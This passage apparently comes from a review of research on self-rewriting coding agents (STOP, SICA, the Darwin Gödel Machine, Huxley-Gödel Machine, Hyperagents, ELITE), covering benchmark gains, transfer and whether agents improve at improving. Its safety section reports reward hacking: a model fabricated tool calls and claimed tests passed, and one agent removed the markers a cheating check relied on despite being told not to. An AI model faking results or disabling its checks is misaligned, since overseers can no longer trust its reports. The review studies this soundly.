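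These comparisons are suggestive but not precise. Three full runs on Polyglot gave a mean of 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the full method was fairly stable there. The paper gives no comparable figures for repeated runs of the reduced versions or for SWE-bench. The full method also cost more, at roughly $22,000 for a SWE-bench run of about two weeks, compared with $10,000 for either the version with a fixed editor or the version without an archive. Some of the extra cost probably came from the method's success, since stronger agents go on to more tests and often cost more to run.

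Another DGM result bears on whether coding skill carries over to self-editing. In the full DGM's SWE-bench run, 41 of 80 new agents (51.3%) could still edit code, compared with 26 of 80 (32.5%) when the first agent made every edit. Improved agents apparently damaged their own code less often. But this measures only whether an agent still works after an edit, not whether improved agents' edits bring larger improvements.

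### Transfer to other models and benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues also ran the discovered agents with models that the search had not used.

| Where the DGM found the agent | Model used in the test | First agent | Best agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
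| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The paper presents both sets of results as evidence that the improvements generalise. The SWE-bench agent's results support this well, but the Polyglot agent gained only about one point with either model. The SWE-bench agent also transferred better across benchmarks. It scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as high as the agent the DGM developed there, while the Polyglot agent reached only 24.5% on SWE-bench, against 20.0% for the initial agent. SWE-bench tasks require working across many files, so they may have pushed the search towards more general tools.

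### The scores today

SICA's 53% and the DGM's 50% date from early 2025. With a newer model, mini-SWE-agent later passed 70% without any self-improvement. Self-rewriting agents have also improved. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Darzi, Balija and He, 2026) cites a result of 78.3% for a later system that used a Qwen model on a 60-problem subset.

SWE-bench Verified has become less useful as a benchmark. In *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, from February 2026, OpenAI reported that the best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI audited 27.6% of the problems, chosen from those that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of the audited problems had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. It concluded that the benchmark no longer measures progress among the most advanced models. The comparisons within each 2025 paper are still informative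 because every version of the agent was tested on the same tasks.

### The DGM paper's criticisms of STOP

Zhang and colleagues argue that STOP's meta-utility does not always match the abilities that self-improvement requires. They also argue that STOP has no open-ended exploration, so it can get stuck on designs that look good in the short term. Both criticisms also apply to Gödel Agent.

The STOP paper had already listed the indirect score and the lack of a population among STOP's limits. The DGM adds a specific way to use a population, keeping weaker agents as starting points for later ones, and an experiment in which this helped.

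It is less clear that the DGM solves the problem with the score, because its measure, like STOP's, leaves out part of what recursive self-improvement needs. STOP rates a program on how well it improves other programs, which is the same kind of work as improving itself, but those programs are small. The DGM rates an agent on fixing software, which is closer to editing a large codebase but does not test whether the agent can improve another agent.

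The paper also describes STOP slightly inaccurately, as a meta agent that generates "downstream agents". STOP's improver produces ordinary programs, such as parity solvers, except when it works on its own code. The description fits ADAS better. The paper is right, however, that STOP updates the improver according to its meta-utility.

Both 2025 papers cite STOP and address the problem it posed, but nothing in either shows that its design came from STOP. In the DGM paper, Zhang and colleagues name SICA as the most similar work and call it concurrent. They credit the Gödel machine, evolution and research on open-ended search for their main ideas. The DGM has a much more concrete connection to ADAS. All three ADAS researchers worked on the DGM, one of its reduced versions imitates ADAS, and its agents run through a function called "forward", as those in ADAS do. The DGM has no comparable borrowing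 from STOP and no experiment that reproduces it.

### Safety measures and a false success

Robeyns and colleagues' main safeguard is that people can watch what SICA does. They consider this a strong safeguard while the model's weights stay fixed, but inadequate by itself for a system that also updates its weights. Besides the overseer, SICA has a web interface that shows each agent's reasoning and actions. However, the overseer is part of the code that SICA can edit, so a self-edit could weaken it. Robeyns and colleagues also suggest adding safety tests to the benchmarks used to choose which agent makes the next edit.

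The DGM runs its agents in isolated environments with time limits, and its archive records where every change came from. Zhang and colleagues report no harmful or malicious behaviour in the main experiments, but warn that repeated self-modification could make an agent's logic harder for people to understand and control.

A side experiment produced a clear case of reward hacking. With very long inputs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out an imaginary tool call and its result, including reports that tests had passed when it had never run them. The team set the DGM to reduce this behaviour. To detect it, they had the agent's code mark real tool use and checked whether the model's text imitated those marks.

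In 150 iterations, one agent scored 1.67 out of 2 through real improvements, such as filtering out tool calls that never happened. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two modifications, but it hadn't fixed the underlying problem. It had removed the marks that the check used to find false tool calls, despite an instruction not to. The score alone ranked this agent first. The team discovered the cheating by reading the code, which supports the case for inspectable scaffolds.

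Zhang and colleagues hid the checking code from the agents during self-modification because the agents cheated more often when they could see it. They do not say how often the agents cheated in either case. The STOP paper reported a rate of sandbox violations, but neither the DGM paper nor the SICA paper reports a rate of unsafe edits, so their results cannot show whether such edits became more or less frequent as the agents improved.

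## Whether these systems get better at improving themselves

SICA and the DGM raised their benchmark scores by rewriting their own code. A rising score does not by itself show that an agent has become better at improving itself, because an agent whose editing skill never changes can also keep adding useful tools. To test for this, researchers have to give an early and a late version of the agent the same starting program and compare how much each improves it. Acceleration would also require gains to grow from round to round, or to come faster and with fewer resources, because the agent keeps getting better at making improvements.

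The DGM's ablations gave some indirect evidence that its agents got better at making improvements, since runs in which agents edited themselves beat runs in which the first agent made every edit. Later work measured this ability more directly.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

SICA always builds on its best agent, and the DGM favours agents with high scores. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue that this is short-sighted, because a high-scoring agent can have poor successors, while a weaker one may have descendants that score much higher. They call an agent and all its descendants a clade, a term the biologist Julian Huxley used for a lineage with a common ancestor. They want to know what score the best member of an agent's clade will have reached when the search ends.

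Nobody can observe that during the search, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) estimates it by pooling the test results of the whole clade so far:

estimate(a) = tests passed by a and its descendants / tests taken by a and its descendants

Suppose agent A passes 4 of 10 tests and its two children pass 7 and 8 of 10. Its estimate combines all three results, giving 19/30, or 63%. Agent B passes 6 of 10, but its two children pass only 3 each, so its estimate is 12/30, or 40%. A search guided by individual scores would rank B higher, but the HGM ranks A higher.

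The HGM chooses which agent to edit by Thompson sampling. It draws a random plausible success rate for each agent's clade, with a wider spread for clades with few results, and edits the agent whose clade has the highest draw. It also separates editing from testing. The DGM tests each new agent on a batch of tasks immediately, whereas the HGM tests agents one task at a time and can stop testing an agent that keeps failing.

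To check the estimate, Wang and colleagues recorded the best score reached by any descendant of each agent in finished searches. They then correlated these scores with the rating each method gave the agent. For the HGM, they left out the agent's own results and the branch containing its best descendant, so that the estimate would not include the result it was meant to predict. The weighted figures give more weight to agents whose ratings are based on more tests.

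| Method | SWE-bench Verified, weighted | Unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Unweighted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SICA | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| DGM | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| HGM | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.87 |

Benchmark scores are therefore weak predictors of how well an agent's descendants will perform. HGM's estimate is a better predictor, although most of its advantage on SWE-bench Verified disappears without the weighting. But these correlations are with the level that descendants reach, not how much they gain. Relatives share code, so a clade may score well because every member inherited a good set of tools, even if none of them is especially good at editing. The correlations help in choosing where to search, but they don't show that the agents got better at improving themselves.

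The team then gave all three methods the same starting agent and 800 tests.

| Method | SWE-bench Verified (60 tasks) | CPU-hours | Polyglot | CPU-hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| DGM | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| HGM | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

The HGM's lead over the DGM is two tasks out of 60. The saving in computing time is clearer, though part of it comes from running edits and tests in parallel. In a larger run on all 500 tasks, the HGM raised an agent using GPT-5 mini from 53.2% to 61.4%. Wang and colleagues call the result human-level because, with GPT-5, this agent scored 57.3% on a related benchmark, SWE-bench Lite, where the best checked entry had 56.7%. That entry used a different model, Claude 4 Sonnet. When both agents used GPT-5 mini, the HGM's agent scored 49.0% and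 the human-designed SWE-agent scored 47.6%, a difference of about four issues out of 300.

The paper also proves that knowing the true potential of every clade would be enough to reproduce the decisions of a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that searching for proofs uses no resources, which sets aside the main practical obstacle to building such a machine. The HGM also has only an estimate of each clade's potential.

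Wang and colleagues credit STOP and Gödel Agent with the first experiments on agents that modify their own scaffolding, but they took their design from the DGM and adapted its published code.

### Hyperagents

The HGM changes how the search picks agents, not how an agent decides what to change. In the DGM, an outside model that the agents cannot edit proposes each change. *Hyperagents*, released in March 2026 and revised that November, removes this fixed step. Jenny Zhang, the first author of the DGM paper, led the work during an internship at Meta.

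The team also made the change because the DGM's argument for recursive improvement applies to little besides programming. An agent that gets better at writing poetry, for example, does not necessarily get better at editing its own code.

A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which solves the problems, and a meta agent, which edits the program, including its own code. The team started with a simple version, in which the task agent sends the problem to a language model once and returns the reply. The meta agent has a shell, a file editor, and access to earlier results and the number of rounds remaining. It is told only to modify any part of the codebase. The full system, DGM-Hyperagents (DGM-H), keeps the DGM's archive and chooses parents in much the same way. The editable code does not include the language model, the tasks, the scoring or the choice of parents.

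The experiments covered four domains:

- **Coding:** the Polyglot exercises.
- **Paper review:** predicting from a paper's text whether a machine-learning conference accepted it.
- **Robot rewards:** writing the reward function that trains a simulated four-legged robot. Agents practised on walking, and the final test asked for a reward that makes the robot raise its body as high as possible.
- **Maths grading:** grading solutions to olympiad problems, with expert grades as the standard. The team reserved this domain for testing transfer.

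On the full Polyglot benchmark, DGM-H's score rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to the original DGM's, so making the meta agent editable gave no clear advantage in coding. The next table shows median test scores over five runs in two other domains, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Method | Paper review | Robot rewards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original DGM | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
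| DGM adapted by hand to each domain | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
| DGM-H with a fixed meta agent, as in ADAS | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| DGM-H without an archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Full DGM-H | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |

DGM-H significantly outperformed every alternative except the DGM that people had adapted by hand. Existing human-written solutions scored 0.630 and 0.348. In the robot test, the obvious approach of rewarding height directly produces a robot that stands as tall as it can, but DGM-H almost always found rewards that made the robot jump.

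The scores of zero in paper review exaggerate the progress. The starting agent answered in the wrong format, so every answer counted as wrong, while a coin flip in the right format would score about 0.5. Much of the rise to 0.71 therefore came from fixing the format, and the wide intervals suggest that the weaker methods fixed it in only some runs.

### Testing the meta agent on its own

To find out whether the meta agent itself had improved, the team measured how much it could raise a task agent's score in k attempts:

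imp@k = score of the best task agent generated − score of the starting task agent

The meta agent stays fixed during this test. The team took one hyperagent from each of five earlier runs on paper review and robot rewards, and separated the accumulated edits to its task agent from those to its meta agent. They then transferred one set of edits, both or neither to maths grading, a domain not used in those runs, and allowed 50 attempts.

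| Part carried over | Median gain over five runs | Smallest and largest gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0.00 | 0.00 and 0.13 |
| Task agent only | 0.10 | 0.00 and 0.56 |
| Meta agent only | 0.62 | 0.55 and 0.66 |
| Both | 0.63 | 0.54 and 0.63 |

The meta agent accounts for nearly all the benefit. This result is the best evidence so far that such a system can get better at improving itself, because the evolved and original meta agents faced the same new task with the same number of attempts. Agents from the hand-adapted DGM had a median gain of zero when the team transferred them.

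The result is harder to interpret because the starting task agent again scored zero due to its answer format. A meta agent that has learned to inspect and repair failed outputs would raise that score a lot. The final scores came close to the 0.670 of a human-designed grader, but the underlying model might grade well once its answers are readable. A starting agent that already used the right format would better test how general the new skill is.

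Some of the changes in the code could help in many domains. Evolved meta agents kept records of scores across generations, stored notes on what had worked, and planned bolder changes when many rounds remained. In one case, the paper reviewer accepted 99% of papers and was right 49% of the time. The meta agent had added a check for lopsided predictions, and the reviewer's accuracy rose to 63% after the correction.

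Evidence of acceleration is much weaker. In another experiment, the team let hyperagents keep rewriting themselves for 200 rounds of maths grading. Those that started from a transferred hyperagent reached 0.640 and those that started from scratch reached 0.610, but the difference was not statistically significant. The transferred agents progressed faster at first, but if their advantage had compounded, the gap should have widened.

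*Hyperagents* states that its results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement". Progress levelled off within a few hundred rounds, possibly because the tasks never changed. The team also tracked progress by rounds rather than computing power, and an evolved agent may make more model calls per round.

### An editable improver, as in STOP

*Hyperagents* cites the STOP paper (Zelikman et al., 2024) among earlier work on self-referential agents. Its system extends the DGM but brings back a feature of STOP, whose improver could rewrite its own prompts and search method. Like STOP, it also keeps the model, the scoring and the outer loop fixed.

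DGM-H's imp@k also resembles STOP's meta-utility in rating an improver by what it produces, though imp@k subtracts the starting score. STOP used its measure to choose the next improver, whereas DGM-H chooses parents by how well their task agents perform, and the team calculated imp@k only afterwards. DGM-H therefore rewards a better meta agent only once it has produced a better task agent.

Zelikman and colleagues also tested transfer by applying one improver from the parity task to five other tasks. Hyperagents added repeated runs and a control that separates the improver from the solver. Its system also has an archive and an editable task agent, which STOP lacked. Hyperagents seems more likely to have returned to the same problem through work on the DGM than to have borrowed from STOP, because nothing in the paper traces its editable meta agent to STOP.

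In a preliminary experiment, the team also let the agents change how parents are chosen, which DGM-H normally keeps fixed. The agents started with random choice and developed selection rules resembling well-known bandit algorithms. Their average score across paper review and robot rewards was 0.491, compared with 0.428 for random choice and 0.532 for the human-written rule. None of these differences was statistically significant.

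### Improvement without benchmark tests

Zelikman and colleagues had avoided SWE-bench because scoring every candidate on it cost too much. The HGM economises on tests, and Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, do without them during the search. Their method, ELITE, works in generations:

1. A language model reads the current agent's code and proposes seven separate improvements.
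2. It implements each one on its own copy of the same parent.
3. Automatic checks discard copies that fail to compile, import or keep the required interfaces.
4. The model compares the surviving copies, looking for changes that fit together, overlap or conflict, and writes a compatible set into one new agent.
5. The new agent replaces its parent if it passes stricter checks that it runs properly. Otherwise the parent stays.

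STOP keeps the candidate with the best score, while ELITE merges parts of several candidates without any information about how well they solve benchmark tasks.

Ren and colleagues compared ELITE with the DGM and the HGM, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash throughout. The DGM and HGM guided their searches with 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of longer software problems. The scores are averages over three runs.

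| Method | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Tests during search | Hours | Model fees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | – | – | – |
| DGM | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 810 | 43.2 | $45 |
| HGM | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 800 | 15.7 | $30 |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 0 | 4.9 | $8 |

ELITE nearly matched the other methods on the tasks they had used for selection and beat them on the two benchmarks that none of the searches had used. With a second model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, ELITE fell further behind on SWE-bench Pro, scoring 45.6% against the DGM's 50.0%, but still led on the other two benchmarks. That comparison used only one run each of the DGM and HGM.

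Selecting agents by their benchmark score seems to have fitted them to that benchmark. When Ren and colleagues kept ELITE's seven candidates but chose the one that scored highest on 30 of the SWE-bench Pro tasks, its SWE-bench Pro score rose to 91.7%, while its Polyglot score fell to 62.0%. Roesner and Kohno (2026) found in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* that self-modifying agents can also inherit flaws from benchmarks.

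ELITE still needs its automatic checks. Without them, the average over the three benchmarks fell to 52.0%, below the starting agent's 62.7%.

The STOP team expected falling prices to make such experiments feasible, and the costs confirm this. A DGM run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000 in 2025, though with a more expensive model and a different set of tests.

Ren and colleagues also tested the agents from one search after it had ended. The first accepted update raised the score from 60.0% to 81.7%, and four more brought it to 86.7%, although the score fell twice in between. More than four-fifths of the gain therefore came before any improved agent could have helped with the editing. Six of the seven first-generation candidates, each with a single improvement, scored between 76.7% and 83.3%. ELITE raises scores with far fewer resources, but this run gives little evidence that the gains came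 from a better improver.

### Why gains might level off

Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, offer a general argument about when self-improvement slows down. Let V₀ be the starting quality, B the highest quality the system can reach, and ηₜ the gain in round t. The gains can never add up to more than the room available:

η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ B − V₀

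If the ceiling B is fixed and every round brings some gain, the gains must shrink toward zero. They can stay above a fixed minimum forever only if B keeps rising, which requires the set of changes the agent can reach to keep growing.

Researchers disagree about what can raise the ceiling on self-improvement. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues suppose that a rewritten scaffold can make new changes possible while the model stays frozen. For example, an agent might write a tool for isolating tests, then attempt repairs it previously could not check. They also assume that each frozen model has a final ceiling that no scaffold can lift, and they name STOP and the DGM as systems to which it applies. On this view, progress with a frozen model must eventually stop, but it need not be slow or steady before then. The team therefore wants safety audits to track changes to the scaffold as well as to the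 model.

The argument does not establish how high the final ceiling is. A frozen model can also do whatever the useful programs it writes can do, as Gödel Agent's search program for the Game of 24 showed. Benchmarks can't show where the ceiling is either, because a percentage score cannot exceed 100, so gains must eventually shrink even if the agent's underlying ability keeps growing.

The evidence in the paper is descriptive. In one experiment, coding agents had four rounds to fix each of 55 software issues. With Claude Sonnet, the average gain fell from 0.156 to 0.068 and then 0.029 over the last three rounds, but solved issues dropped out, leaving fewer and harder ones. The team also studied 401 real sessions of AI-assisted programming. In 70% of those with more than one commit (a saved set of changes), the amount of code changed declined during the session. The same pattern appeared in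 9,395 sessions from before AI tools, so it may be how people edit software.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose an experiment that could distinguish between these explanations, but they have not run it. It would keep one model fixed and compare four scaffolds: one with no tools, one that can run tests, one that can also search code, and one that can write new tools and keep them. Each scaffold would run on the same tasks for the same number of rounds, even after a success. If the richer scaffolds solved no additional tasks given many attempts, the hypothesis that scaffolds extend what a frozen model can do would fail for those scaffolds.

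### AI research in a laboratory

Forecasts of rapid self-improvement are mostly about people and AI systems at an AI company working together on new training methods, data and experiments to produce a new model. STOP and the later systems that rewrite scaffolds keep the model frozen. A plateau in Hyperagents is therefore weak evidence against faster progress at AI companies, and faster progress there does not show that a frozen model can improve at an accelerating rate by rewriting its scaffold.

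In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that AI able to replace a company's best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Their main evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and would not have been surprised by any multiple from 1.3 to 3. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

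From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In one of their models, they also assume that the figure was 1.2 in May. If both numbers are right, the speed-up grew within six months, which would be closer to acceleration than any result from the scaffold experiments. Outsiders cannot check the estimate well, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Researchers at both organisations were also significantly uncertain about how to interpret it.
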